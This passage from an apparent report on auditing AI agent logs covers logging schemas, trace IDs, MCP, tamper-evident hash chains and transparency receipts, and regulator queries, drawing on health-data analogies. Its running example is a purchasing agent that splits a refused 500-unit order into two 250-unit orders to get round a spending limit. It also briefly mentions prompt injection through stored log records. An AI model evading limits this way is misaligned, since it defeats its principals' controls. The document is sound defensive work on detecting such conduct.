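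The tool's developer should assign the code, because the agent's vendor may know little more than the tool's name. But a fixed code can be wrong, since the effect of an action sometimes depends on the deployer's settings. For example, if a deployer configures its storage service to keep old versions of every file, the service's erase command becomes reversible. Ideally the tool would return a code for the actual effect along with its result. The log should also keep the tool's name beside the code, so an auditor who doubts the code can check it.

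### What a certificate missed

In 2014, US hospitals and clinics were upgrading to electronic health record (EHR) systems certified for the second stage of a federal incentive program called Meaningful Use. A certified system had to produce documents in C-CDA, a set of templates based on HL7's document standard. The SMART C-CDA Collaborative, a project of researchers and vendors, checked how well this worked.

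D'Amore, Mandel and colleagues (2014), in *Are Meaningful Use Stage 2 certified EHRs ready for interoperability?*, examined 91 sample documents from 21 technologies. They found 615 errors and variations in how the documents expressed data, about 29 per technology, and grouped the obstacles to exchange into 11 areas. HealthExec's *Study finds Stage 2 EHRs not ready for data sharing* adds that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT funded the project. That office also ran the certification program, so it was funding a review of its own work.

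Some of the 615 observations were mistakes, but others were differences the standard allowed, which no conformance test would catch. SMART Health IT's *C-CDAs*, a follow-up to the study, reports that in many cases even a human reader could not have worked out what a document meant about the patient, and predicts that this will not surprise the vendors. The researchers recommended more robust examples, validation of codes and fewer optional data elements. An agent schema can include all of these from the start, which would take much less work than adding them to C-CDA after hospitals had installed the software.

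The OMOP query failed in a different way. It ran on both systems with minor changes and returned useful information for all five patients, but at first it wrongly indicated that none of them had seen a doctor at UCSF. The two systems used different catalogs of medical specialties, and the query contained only the VA's codes. When the researchers added codes from the other catalog, the query found visits at UCSF, including 22 to eye doctors.

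D'Amore and colleagues inspected each product's output, whereas Purmal and colleagues tested two systems with the same question. The studies measured different things, so comparing them cannot show whether exchange improved in the 11 years between them. Agent logs need both kinds of test, because a query across several products can fail even when each product passes on its own.

### Test tools and connectathons

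Developers can already run the first kind of test on agent software. Weaver's "live-check" command compares the data an application emits with a set of definitions and reports where they differ. OpenInference's *GenAI Conformance* describes a test program built around this command. The program runs OpenInference's logging code against imitation model services that give fixed replies, then lists which standard fields appeared and which were missing. The replies are fixed because a real model might behave differently on each run, and nobody could tell whether the agent or the logging had changed.

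OpenTelemetry has tried using agents to write the logging code. Its *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes a team of agents that inspects a software framework, plans how to log its operations, writes the code and checks it with Weaver. Engineers review both the plan and the result. This could remove much of the work of supporting a new schema, which has been vendors' best reason not to support one.

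Checking output against definitions will catch some of the faults in Groves's survey. Spring AI, for example, sends every value as text, so a count of 42 tokens arrives as the characters "42". But the check would miss a value that is valid and wrong, like the "normal" flag on the high glucose result. Groves advises engineers to inspect the raw output themselves rather than trust claims of compatibility.

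At HL7's connectathons, developers bring working software, pair up with other teams and try to exchange data in scripted scenarios. When an exchange fails, the people who wrote both programs are in the room, often with the people who wrote the standard, so they can find out whether the fault is in the code or the specification. HL7 also uses the results to rate the maturity of each part of FHIR. To reach the second level, a part must have worked among at least three independently developed systems, for instance at a connectathon.

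A connectathon for agent logs would need a third participant to act as the auditor. One vendor's agent would carry out a task, another vendor's software would read the log, and the auditor would ask questions about it. Five products writing logs and three reading them would make 15 pairs to test.

### A test set for agent logs

The organizers can know the correct answers if they control the systems the agent acts on. They would supply a mock ordering system and payment service that keep their own exact record of every request, then compare the agent's log with that record. The following scenarios cover the most important cases in the split order.

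| Scenario | What happens in the test | What the log must show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused | The ordering system rejects 500 units at $30, once with an error and once with an ordinary message | Two attempts with their arguments, both refused under the same limit, and no purchase |
| Retried | The system accepts an order but its reply gets lost, so the agent sends the identical request again | Two attempts linked to each other, and one purchase |
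| Approved | The agent places two identical orders; a manager approves the first, and the second goes through without approval | The manager's name, the time and the text on the screen for the first order; "none" for the second |
| Delegated | An employee lets an agent spend up to $10,000; the agent lets a second agent spend up to $5,000, which pays $4,000 and then tries to pay $6,000 | The chain from the employee to each payment request, with both limits; one payment completed and one refused |

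The retry is easy to confuse with the split order because in both cases the agent tries again after an order fails. A retry repeats the same request after a technical fault, whereas the retailer's agent changed the request after a refusal. Labeling both as "retry" in the log would hide the conduct that an auditor is looking for, so the test should include a resubmission in smaller parts alongside the retry.

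After each run, the person playing the auditor would ask how many orders the agent attempted, how many took effect, who approved each one and on whose authority the agent acted. An answer of "undecidable" should count as a gap, and a wrong answer as a failure, because it gives the auditor no reason to ask for more.

Organizers should give vendors the four scenarios in advance but vary the amounts, the wording of refusals and the order of events. Otherwise, a vendor could tune its product to the known cases. Organizers should run every test twice, first with the product's default settings and then with the vendor's recommended settings, and publish both results, because a product that relies on opt-in fields could fail the first run and pass the second.

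## Joining logs from several organizations and detecting changes to them

Even if every organization in the split order kept good records in the same schema, an auditor would still have to work out which records belong to the same purchase and whether anyone had changed them. The retailer's log might identify the purchase by a trace ID, the supplier's by an order number, and the payment service's only by payer and amount.

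### Matching patients without a shared number

American hospitals have the same problem when joining patient records. HIPAA called for a national patient identifier in 1996, but Congress later barred the health department from spending money to adopt one. Hospitals therefore match records by comparing names, birth dates, addresses and similar details, which can change or be mistyped.

A changed surname can prevent two records of the same patient from being matched, and two patients who share a name and birth date can be mistaken for one person. Writing names and addresses in a standard format helps with spelling differences but solves neither problem.

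A logging schema that standardized company names but had no shared identifier could have similar problems. Agent logs have one advantage over hospital records, because software can attach an identifier to every order it sends, whereas a patient arrives at a new clinic without one.

### Passing a trace ID along

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the main standards body for the web, defines a short header for this purpose. When the retailer's agent sends its first small order, the header might look like this, with invented values:

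```
traceparent: 00-7d20f3a96b1c48e5902d7ac4b85f13e1-5c1e88d20a7b4f36-01
```

The parts are the version of the format, the trace ID, the ID of the step that sent the request, and a flag. The supplier's software keeps the trace ID and records 5c1e…36 as the parent of its own step. If it then calls another service, it sends the same trace ID with its own step's ID in the third position:

```
traceparent: 00-7d20f3a96b1c48e5902d7ac4b85f13e1-e94b07a15dc2863f-01
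```

An auditor with both logs can search for one trace ID and rebuild a single tree. A companion header, tracestate, can hold up to 32 entries for vendors' own identifiers.

The final "01" means that the retailer's software may have recorded the request. It is also a recommendation that the supplier do the same, which a busy supplier can ignore.

A bigger weakness is that a company may restart the trace, replacing the incoming trace ID with a new one. W3C asks vendors to keep restarts rare, but it suggests them for some requests to or from outside services, which is where an auditor most needs the link. Companies have good reason to restart, since a trace ID can reveal that two requests came from the same customer, and an attacker can forge one to scramble the receiver's records. The supplier could start its own trace and store the retailer's ID in a separate field, marked as the sender's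 claim. A shared schema should require that field for every request from outside.

The trace ID also covers only one run of the agent. If the retailer's agent had placed the two small orders the next morning, they would probably have had a different trace ID from the refused attempt. A purchase that may take several runs needs a task number that stays the same across all of them. The principal's name has to be sent separately too, because the standard forbids personal information in either header.

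### What the Model Context Protocol carries

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and replies between them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the version dated July 28, reserves places in each request for `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`, a list of other details. Some developers already sent these, but MCP had not standardized their names. According to Model Context Protocol's proposal that did so, traces would have broken if some developers had added a prefix to `traceparent` and others had not.

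The trace entries are optional. Every request must include the protocol version and what the client software can do, but the client's name is optional, and nobody verifies it. The specification advises against relying on the name for security decisions. It reserves no entry for a principal or a delegation chain.

The same version removed sessions. Previously, a tool's server could issue a session ID that every later request had to carry, so the server could group those requests in its log. Now each request is self-contained, and a server may not assume that two requests on one connection belong to the same conversation. As Model Context Protocol (2026) explains, this lets any of a company's servers answer any request. However, the log of the retailer's ordering tool will show the refused attempt and the two small orders as three unrelated requests unless the agent sends a trace ID or the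 tool issues something like a basket number.

A tool can also pause until it receives an answer, such as whether to delete three files. The client then resends the original call with the answer, so an auditor who counted requests would count that action twice.

MCP is phasing out its own logging feature and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records, so deployers will inherit the defaults described earlier. According to the summary of Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging. This overstates the gap in tracing, since the names of trace entries are now fixed, although a vendor can still omit every entry. Duraphe credits the new version of MCP with letting companies decide centrally which agents may reach which systems. Such a decision shows that the purchasing agent was allowed to place orders,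 but it doesn't identify who requested this order.

### Identities and authority

An agent's identifier should be hard to fake and should stay the same for years. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* makes the identifier hard to fake by using a hash of the agent's public key, so the supplier can check that whoever signed an order holds the matching private key. But a new key would produce a new identifier, and ATI does not cover key replacement. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, has the operator assign an identifier that survives restarts and model updates, with a separate field for the signing key. This works better for an auditor searching a year of logs, as long as a certificate ties each key to the identifier.

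The delegation chain shows who authorized an action, and it can also join logs. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, when one agent asks another to act, the second agent's record includes the first agent's identity, the limits of the authority it passed on, and a hash of the first agent's log record of the request. If the supplier stored a hash of the retailer's order record, an auditor could pair the two records exactly, and if the retailer's record later changed, it would no longer match the hash. For requests between companies, Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend a signed token stating the limits of the authority, which would make it hard for the retailer to deny having granted it.

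Two organizations will compute the same hash only if they start from identical bytes. If one product writes a quantity as the number 500 and the other as the text "500", the hashes will differ. Steven Mih (2026) reported at the July IETF meeting that seven parties at a hackathon had run into this problem. Each had devised its own rule for turning a record into an identifier, and one learned "the hard way" to hash an identifier's raw bytes rather than its printed form. Mih was proposing a common rule and so had an interest in the finding, but a logging schema does need such a rule.

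### The split order, joined

Here are the main records of the split order, with invented identifiers and times. The supplier started its own traces and kept the retailer's trace ID in a separate field. The payment service kept neither the trace ID nor the order numbers.

| Event | Whose log | Retailer's trace ID | Order number | Time in that log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order for 500 units refused | Retailer | 7d20…e1 | None | 09:14:02.1 |
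| First order approved | Retailer's approval system | None | 881 | 09:16:08.5 |
| First order sent, 250 units | Retailer | 7d20…e1 | 881 | 09:16:10.0 |
| First order received | Supplier | 7d20…e1 | 881 | 09:16:07.2 |
| Second order approved | Retailer's approval system | None | 882 | 09:21:38.0 |
| Second order sent, 250 units | Retailer | 7d20…e1 | 882 | 09:21:40.0 |
| Second order received | Supplier | 7d20…e1 | 882 | 09:21:37.2 |
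| Two payments of $7,500 | Payment service | None | None | 09:30:05 and 09:30:06 |

The trace ID connects the refused attempt to both orders at the retailer and the supplier, and the order numbers connect the approvals to those orders. The auditor has to match the payments by comparing payer, payee, amount and time, much as a hospital matches patient records by name and birth date. The total is $15,000, but the auditor can't tell which payment was for which order. That would matter if the service later refunded one of them.

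The times contain a trap. According to the supplier's log, the first order arrived at 09:16:07.2, before the manager had approved it. It also arrived before the retailer sent it, which is impossible, so the clocks must disagree. Suppose the retailer's log shows that the supplier's reply arrived at 09:16:10.6, and the supplier's log shows that it left at 09:16:07.4. The auditor can then estimate the difference with the formula that computers use to set their clocks over a network:

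> offset = ((received − sent) + (reply sent − reply received)) / 2
> = ((07.2 − 10.0) + (07.4 − 10.6)) / 2 = −3.0 seconds

The supplier's clock is about three seconds slow. The messages were in transit for a total of 0.4 seconds, so this estimate can be wrong by at most half that, or 0.2 seconds. On the retailer's clock, the order arrived at about 09:16:10.2, after the approval. Without this correction, an auditor might have reported an unapproved order. The calculation needs all four times, so the schema should have the sender record when it sent each message and the receiver record when it arrived.

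### Making changes detectable

The retailer could still have edited its log before the auditor arrived. *Auditable Agents* rates protection against such edits from 0, for a log that people can change without leaving a trace, to 3.

Level 1 is append-only storage, which allows new entries but not edits or deletions. It works as long as the auditor trusts whoever administers the storage.

At level 2, each record also contains a hash computed from the record before it:

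> hash of record n = H(contents of record n, hash of record n − 1)

If the refused attempt is record 2 and somebody deletes it, the hash stored in record 3 no longer matches the record before it. But the retailer controls the whole log, so it could recompute every hash from record 3 onward and leave no visible break in the chain.

Level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check who produced the records. A thief without the signing key cannot forge the signatures, but the retailer has the key and can sign a rewritten log. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* acknowledges that anyone holding an organization's logging key could create a different history that passes every check.

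To prevent this, someone outside the retailer has to hold evidence of the original. A transparency service receives each signed record, or only its hash, adds it to an append-only list, and returns a signed receipt. If the retailer later rewrites its log, the new version won't match the receipts. Emirdag requires the service to have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behavior, and says the guarantees are void if one company fills both roles. The retailer and the service could still forge records if they colluded.

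Registering each record with two services makes collusion harder. By July 2026 the IETF had published standards for the architecture of these services and for their receipts. At the hackathon, participants registered one signed statement with two services of different design, one of them run by Mih's group, and both receipts passed verification.

Hardware attestation lets an outsider check the program that writes the log. A security chip signs a measurement of the software running on a machine, and the outsider can compare that measurement with the one expected for the approved version. ATI's prototype makes a similar comparison for an agent's model, tools and instructions, but relies on the host's own reports, which a compromised host could falsify.

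Even a chip's signature covers only the machine. At the same meeting, Anton Sokolov described a test case in which a record was valid and properly registered, but the attestation failed because it lacked a fresh random number from the verifier. Without that number, the evidence about the machine might have been old. His answer was to keep the record as verified and reject the claim about the machine.

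### What the tests caught

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these layers one at a time on a log of 10,000 invented events, which they tampered with at ten positions, including the last two. A "fork" here means keeping two versions of the log and showing each to different people.

| Protection | Edits caught | Deletions caught | Reorderings caught | Forks caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
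| None | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hash chain | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| + batches of 100 events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| + public record of each batch | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The hash chain missed changes to the last event because no later record contained its hash, and batching fixed this. The software hashes the 100 events in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, represents the whole batch. The retailer can prove that one event belongs to the batch by supplying only about seven other hashes.

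Forks, which are differing versions of the same log, passed every internal check because each version was consistent with itself. The researchers detected them by publishing a hash of each batch of log entries, linked to the previous batch, on a public ledger that no single party controls (a blockchain). A retailer could still show two auditors different logs, but only one would match the ledger.

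There were no false alarms. These results mostly confirm that the software works as the mathematics predicts, but they don't show how well it would hold up against a determined insider. The researchers note that someone who takes over the machine could cut off the end of the log unless a copy exists elsewhere.

A short test of ATI's log gave a similar result. Its signed hash chain revealed every kind of altered field and a forged signature, but not records deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. A receipt giving each record's position would make these deletions detectable for registered records.

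ATI is better known for raising the share of attacks stopped from 43% to 84% in a simulation with 14 kinds of attack and five models. For three of the attacks, the researchers ran only some of the configurations and filled in the remaining results. For the 11 attacks they ran in every configuration, the share rose from 40% to 80%. The log didn't contribute to these figures because it doesn't block requests. It did flag one attack that the other defenses mostly let through, in which a request combined private data from two offices. A legitimate request would look the same, so ATI leaves the decision to a reviewer. The split order is similar because each step was permitted and only the combination was suspicious.

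### What protection costs

*Auditable Agents* describes Aegis, a program that stops each tool call before it runs, scans its contents, checks it against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 1% of calls were delayed by more than 23.1 milliseconds. If all 40 steps of a purchase by the retailer's agent were tool calls, Aegis would add about a third of a second in total, which is short compared with model calls that take one to 30 seconds each. Its mistakes could be a bigger problem than the delay, because it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

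Most of that delay probably comes from the policy check and the exchange with Aegis's server. Bindschaedler and colleagues timed only the recording, on one computer, and found a median of 48 microseconds per event. Preparing the entry for the public ledger, which happened once every 100 events, took up to about 30 milliseconds. In a simulation with no network, ATI's checks took about 174 microseconds per request, mostly to verify signatures. The figures differ mainly because they measure different work, and none of them measures how a system would perform with thousands of agents writing at once.

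At the researchers' projected prices, publishing batches for the retailer's 40,000 daily spans would cost about 92 cents a day on a low-cost blockchain and about $2,750 a day on the main Ethereum network. A batch would fill about every three and a half minutes, and an intruder could rewrite its records unnoticed until it is published.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Like a signed VAC record, all of these methods protect only what somebody has already recorded. If the retailer's software never recorded the refused order, the chain would still be unbroken, the signatures valid and the receipts in order. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system.

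Emirdag numbers the records in sequence, which exposes a missing record only if it disappeared after receiving a number. Emirdag argues that a gap would reveal suppression even if someone had compromised the recording software, but such software could discard a refusal before numbering it and leave no gap. Attested hardware would help if every tool call had to pass through an approved recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this to future work, and an agent with another route to the tool could still avoid the recorder.

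A counterparty's log can expose some omissions. Suppose the retailer deletes the second order and rebuilds its chain. The supplier still has two orders and the payment service two payments, so their totals no longer match the retailer's. If the retailer's agent signed the second order, the supplier can also prove that the agent sent it. To make such comparisons routine, the recipient of each message could sign an acknowledgment containing the message's hash, and the sender could keep that acknowledgment in its own log. If either side then deleted its record of the exchange, the other's log would still contain evidence of it.

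The refused attempt is harder to corroborate because it never reached the supplier. The best outside source is the vendor of the retailer's agent, if the vendor runs the model on its own machines. After the ordering system refused the 500 units, the agent's software sent the text of the refusal back to the model, so the vendor may have a copy. An auditor should ask for it early, before the vendor deletes it. If the retailer runs the model itself, there may be no outside copy.

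### When the logs are gone

Researchers have also tried to recover information from an agent's output alone. *Auditable Agents* describes implicit execution tracing, which slightly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. Readers don't notice the shifts, but an auditor with the keys can estimate which agent wrote each part of a text.

In tests with teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. The order it recovered for the agents' contributions to the final text scored 0.91 to 0.95 on a measure of similarity to the true order. In a separate test that stripped out all agent identifiers, attribution accuracy fell to 21% to 24%. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so this may be close to chance. But the comparison methods scored 4% at most, which suggests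 that the accuracy measure is stricter than this calculation assumes.

The method works only if the vendor built it in before the agent ran. It might identify which agent wrote a long message to the supplier, but an order consisting of a product code and the number 250 has too few words to carry a pattern. The method also cannot reconstruct events, show whether an agent followed a rule, or repair an altered record.

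## Giving outside auditors access without exposing everything

The text the retailer's agent produced between the refusal and the first small order is probably the best evidence of why it split its order. The same text may contain the supplier's discount, a customer's name and a password that somebody pasted into the instructions. An auditor who reads all of it learns far more than whether the agent kept to a $10,000 limit, but may have to guess why the agent split the order without seeing any of it.

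A log can still expose sensitive information after the prompts are removed. Birkholz and colleagues point out that an agent's reasoning can include guesses about someone's health or politics, and that tool names and arguments show how a company's systems fit together. An attacker can use software versions to work out which known flaws to try. Even when the content is encrypted, an outsider may be able to infer how often the agent runs, which types of tools it uses and how often it fails.

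### What OpenTelemetry leaves out, and why

OpenTelemetry makes recording a model's instructions, inputs and outputs opt-in, on the grounds that they are sensitive and often large. Storing them can be expensive and conflict with regulations. It also puts data meant for different people in the same place. For example, an engineer investigating why a purchase took nine seconds needs the timings but not the customer messages stored with them.

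These are good reasons, but the default hinders an auditor more than any restriction on access would. An auditor can negotiate for access to a record that a deployer is withholding, but the default leaves no record to negotiate over.

Keeping the content in a separate store, as OpenTelemetry recommends for production, works better for audits because the store can have its own access controls. The retailer could let an outside auditor read every trace but release the stored messages only for purchases under investigation.

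However, the content can change before it is stored. OpenTelemetry lets a deployer add a function that processes, and may edit, each message before it is saved. If the deployer also records messages on spans, the spans get the edited version. Products may also shorten long messages. These features help remove passwords or save space, but an auditor could receive a conversation that looks complete even though it stops just before the refusal. A shared schema should require a marker wherever software has removed or shortened text, with the name of the rule it applied.

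### How long the records last

Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping agent records for at least 12 months. They also list minimum retention periods from several frameworks. The EU AI Act requires six months for high-risk systems, but the retailer's purchasing agent is probably not one, so the Act may set no minimum for it. Payment card industry rules require 12 months, with three of them immediately available. US federal cloud services must keep logs for 30 months, the last 18 in cold storage.

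An auditor who needs logs from several organizations must collect them before the shortest retention period ends. If the payment service keeps records for a year and the agent's vendor keeps them for 30 days, an auditor who arrives in the third month can add up the payments but cannot get the vendor's copy of the refusal.

Keeping everything for longer conflicts with the privacy principle that companies should delete personal data they no longer need. Birkholz and colleagues suggest separating personal data from the rest of the audit trail, deleting it on a schedule and keeping a hash. The retailer might keep quantities, outcomes and approvals for several years but delete prompts after one year. The hash would be useful only if somebody else had kept the prompt. The record should also include the note "deleted on schedule" and the date, so that an auditor doesn't think the prompt was never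 recorded.

Some model vendors offer zero-retention contracts, under which they store neither prompts nor outputs after returning a response. Deployers like these contracts because a vendor can't leak data it hasn't stored. But if the retailer had such a contract, the auditor would lose the best outside copy of the refusal, leaving only the retailer's. As a partial remedy, if the contract allowed it, the vendor could keep just a hash of each request and response, and an auditor could check the retailer's copy against it.

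### Four ways to give access

| Design | What leaves the deployer | Best use | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full copies to a central body | Everything | Joining logs and asking new questions later | One breach exposes every deployer |
| Redacted or hashed records, with disclosure on request | Partly hidden records, then the fields the auditor asks for | Checking particular cases | The auditor has to know what to ask for |
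| Inspection on the deployer's premises | The auditor's notes | Understanding one case in full | Slow, and dependent on the deployer's search tools |
| Queries sent to the data | Counts and other summaries | Comparing many deployers | Limited to what the shared fields can express |

Full copies of the logs give auditors the most freedom. A central body could match the retailer's refused order with the supplier's two acceptances without asking either company for help. But it would also hold competitors' prices in one place, and any working passwords in the prompts. With millions of records, it would probably want to use AI to read them, which could interfere with the audit. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a malicious prompt in a stored record may take effect if another AI system processes it.

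Under the second design, the deployer replaces each sensitive field with a hash and keeps the original. An ordinary hash would be too easy to reverse. Most order quantities are whole numbers below 10,000, so anyone could hash all of those numbers and see which one matched. The deployer therefore adds a long random number, different for each field:

> hidden quantity = H(500, random number)

When the auditor asks for the quantity, the deployer reveals both 500 and the random number, and the auditor recomputes the hash. If the deployer claimed the quantity was 50, the hash would not match. The deployer can sign the list of hashes instead of the original fields, so the signature stays valid whichever fields it later reveals.

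A matching hash proves that nobody has changed a field since the deployer hashed it, but it doesn't help the auditor find the right field. If the quantities were hidden, the retailer's log would show only one refusal and two ordinary orders. Fields that auditors need for common rules should therefore stay readable, and deployers should mainly hide free text. That text is also hard to redact automatically, because software can recognize a card number by its pattern but may miss a sentence that reveals next season's prices.

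Some privacy measures would also make logs harder to join. Birkholz and colleagues recommend session identifiers that outsiders cannot link, except where linking is necessary. An auditor reconstructing the split order needs to link these sessions, so the deployer may have to disclose the connection separately.

An auditor who visits the deployer can read the full record, see the approval screen and ask the manager about it. A visit is probably the best way to settle a disputed case, but it is a poor way to compare 20 deployers, and a second auditor would need to make another visit to check the first one's conclusions.

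### How the FDA questions data it does not hold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the fourth design to monitor the safety of medicines already on sale. Its Sentinel system draws mainly on insurance claims. The insurers and other organizations that contribute this data, known as Data Partners, keep it themselves.

Each partner converts its data into the Sentinel Common Data Model, a fixed set of tables for facts such as diagnoses and prescriptions. According to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025), the partner then runs a program that checks more than 900 parameters and lists errors and anomalies for the partner to review. Studies can use the data only after these steps.

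When the FDA has a question, the Operations Center, which runs the system under contract, prepares a program that specifies the drug, the patients and the outcome, and sends it to the partners. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and returns a summary, and the center combines the summaries into a report for the FDA. Under the Sentinel Initiative's *Principles & Policies*, partners send information about individual patients only when a question specifically requires it, and they remove names and other direct identifiers first.

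As of October 2025, Sentinel Initiative (2025) counted 138.7 million people whose data were still accumulating and 405.0 million patients with both drug and medical coverage at some point since 2000. *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), FDA's minutes of a December meeting with drug companies, reports 784 completed analyses since 2016.

One of these concerned ustekinumab, a drug that suppresses the immune system and so carries a risk of serious infection. The FDA wanted to know about that risk in patients with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. It judged that it could answer the question using Sentinel, so it did not require the manufacturer to run a study. The FDA concluded from the results that the existing warnings were adequate.

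The FDA often can't answer a safety question with Sentinel's main analysis system. From 2022 to 2024, it found the system insufficient for 134 safety concerns. The most common reason, apart from problems specific to pregnancy, was that insurance claims lack clinical details such as laboratory results. In nine cases, part of the problem was that the data omit over-the-counter medicines. An insurer receives no claim when a patient buys a painkiller at a supermarket, so a query would count that patient as not taking it.

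Refused orders create the same problem in agent logs. The FDA deals with this problem by deciding whether the data are sufficient before relying on them and recording the reason if they aren't. OHDSI (2026), the research collaboration behind the OMOP data model, also checks first, using summary profiles of each database in its network of 42 data sources to judge whether a study is feasible.

This design depends on a strict shared schema because the person who writes the query never sees the rows. An auditor with full copies of the logs might notice that one vendor writes "refused" and another "rejected", and could search for both. A distributed query would miss the records with the unexpected word and return a lower count, much as the OMOP query at first found no doctor visits at UCSF.

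Queries also work best when each deployer holds all the records needed for its own answer. In Sentinel, a patient who changes insurers may get a second identifier, and the Operations Center notes that linking separate sources requires common methods and considerable money. An investigator matching the retailer's orders to the payment service's records would face the same difficulty and would probably need the records themselves.

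The FDA is reconsidering the distributed design. At a November 2025 meeting, FDA officials described a planned Sentinel 3.0 that would hold the data centrally, and in December they proposed that agency staff run the analyses. The agency has since revised the framework in its *Draft Request for Proposal* for Sentinel 3.0 and is now considering a "data broker" that would provide access to several kinds of data. FDA's *Intent to Award Sole Source Contract* (2026) announces a contract to keep the current system running in the meantime. Sentinel shows that distributed queries can work nationally, but it doesn't seem to show that they are the cheapest or most convenient arrangement.

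### Twenty deployers and one query

Suppose a regulator asks 20 deployers how many refused orders their agents resubmitted in parts within an hour. All 20 use the core fields proposed earlier, plus a purchasing profile that gives fixed names to the supplier, item and quantity. The regulator sends each of them this program:

```
WITH refused AS (
  SELECT record_id, supplier, item, quantity, end_time
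  FROM actions
  WHERE action_code = 'commit_to_buy'
    AND outcome = 'refused'
    AND end_time >= '2026-07-01'
    AND end_time <  '2026-10-01'
),
resubmitted AS (
  SELECT r.record_id
  FROM refused r
  JOIN actions a
    ON  a.action_code = 'commit_to_buy'
    AND a.outcome = 'completed'
    AND a.supplier = r.supplier
    AND a.item = r.item
    AND a.quantity < r.quantity
    AND a.start_time > r.end_time
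    AND a.start_time <= r.end_time + INTERVAL '1 hour'
  GROUP BY r.record_id, r.quantity
  HAVING COUNT(*) >= 2
     AND SUM(a.quantity) >= r.quantity
)
SELECT COUNT(*) AS resubmitted_in_parts
FROM resubmitted;
```

The first part lists purchases refused between July and September. For each one, the second part looks for two or more smaller purchases of the same item from the same supplier within the next hour whose total reaches the refused quantity. The retailer's split order counts once because its two purchases of 250 add up to the refused 500.

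The pattern the program finds is not always a violation. A buyer might have told the agent to split an order because the warehouse had room for only half of it. The program would not count an order that the agent split between two suppliers.

Nine deployers return counts of 14, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 63. The other 11 return zero, but six of them do not log refused orders. At those six, the first part of the program produces an empty list, so the second part has nothing to match and the program returns zero without an error. If the regulator doesn't know this, it might report that most of the deployers had no such cases.

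| Deployers | Refused orders in their logs | Count returned | What the regulator should report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 that log refusals | 2,100 | 63 | 63 |
| 5 that log refusals | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 that do not log refusals | 0 | 0 | Undecidable |

Among the 14 deployers that log refusals, agents split and resubmitted 63 of 2,500 refused orders (about 2.5%). That is an average of 4.5 per deployer, so if the six that don't log refusals were similar, the query missed about 27 cases. They may not be similar, since a company that doesn't log them may be careless in other ways too.

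The misleading zeros would also reward poor logging, because a deployer that started recording refusals could see its count rise from zero to five and appear to have become worse.

The program should check the deployer's statement of what the log covers, and return "undecidable" unless that coverage includes refusals for the whole quarter. Returning the number of refused orders would not be enough, because a count of zero could mean either that the agent never exceeded its limits or that the log did not record refusals. Because the deployer writes the coverage statement, the regulator cannot rely on it without verification.

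### Who chooses the records

Sending only counts can still expose individuals. If a company has one buyer, a count of one points to that person. Someone who can send many narrow queries can also isolate an employee by subtracting the count for everyone else in the department from the count for the whole department. A regulator could combine small counts before publishing them, and publish its queries so that deployers and their staff can see what it asks. The FDA publishes the results of Sentinel's analyses, along with the code for those that test whether a drug affects an outcome.

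Companies also have commercial objections. A count of refusals shows how often a company's controls stop its agents, and full records can expose prices, instructions and the vendor's methods. A hired reviewer may later work for a competitor. Sentinel Initiative bars public disclosure of a partner's confidential information without written consent, unless the law requires it. It also requires each partner's permission before anyone reuses data from one Sentinel activity in another. The confidentiality rule would suit agent logs, but the reuse rule could let a deployer block a follow-up inquiry when the first results looked bad.

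Auditors can object that a deployer who selects the records can shape the finding without falsifying anything. It could offer records from a quarter with few incidents, load only two of its three purchasing agents into the shared tables, or redact a refusal as a trade secret. Sentinel's partners also prepare their own data, but the FDA uses it to study drugs and usually doesn't learn which partner supplied which figures. A regulator of agents is studying the deployers themselves, so it has to know which one gave each answer.

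I would put more weight on the auditors' argument, because several of the objections concern how much an auditor sees, and a deployer can limit that without choosing the cases. The regulator could run its query everywhere, then pick 50 purchases at random from each deployer and compare the original records with the shared tables. If 5% of a deployer's table entries were wrong, the chance of finding at least one would be:

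> 1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

If only 1% were wrong, the chance would fall to about 39%. The sample should come from a list that the deployer doesn't control, such as the receipts held by a transparency service. Sentinel has a similar fallback in medical charts, which researchers still treat as the best check on what insurance claims appear to show.

An auditor needs access rights to do any of this. The AI Act gives authorities access to certain logs on a reasoned request, but a hired reviewer has only the rights in the contract, which the deployer helps to write. The contract should let the reviewer choose the period, the agents and the sample. In return, the deployer should get a record of what the reviewer saw. Birkholz and colleagues call for such a record whenever authorities obtain logs, including who had access, when, on what legal basis and to which data. They add that this record may contain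 personal data, so it must be protected too.

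## Finding what the schema leaves out

An auditor with access to every record can still reach a wrong conclusion if the log has no way to record an event, because people tend to assume that an event missing from the log didn't happen.

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star's *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book about how classifications affect the work they describe, recounts an attempt to fill such a gap. Hospital records contained a lot about doctors' orders but little about nursing, which hospitals often included in the room charge. Researchers at the University of Iowa therefore built the Nursing Interventions Classification, a list of several hundred named and defined tasks. It covers wound care and medication, as well as using humor to ease a patient's tension. Once a task has a code, a hospital can count it, pay for it and study whether it helps.

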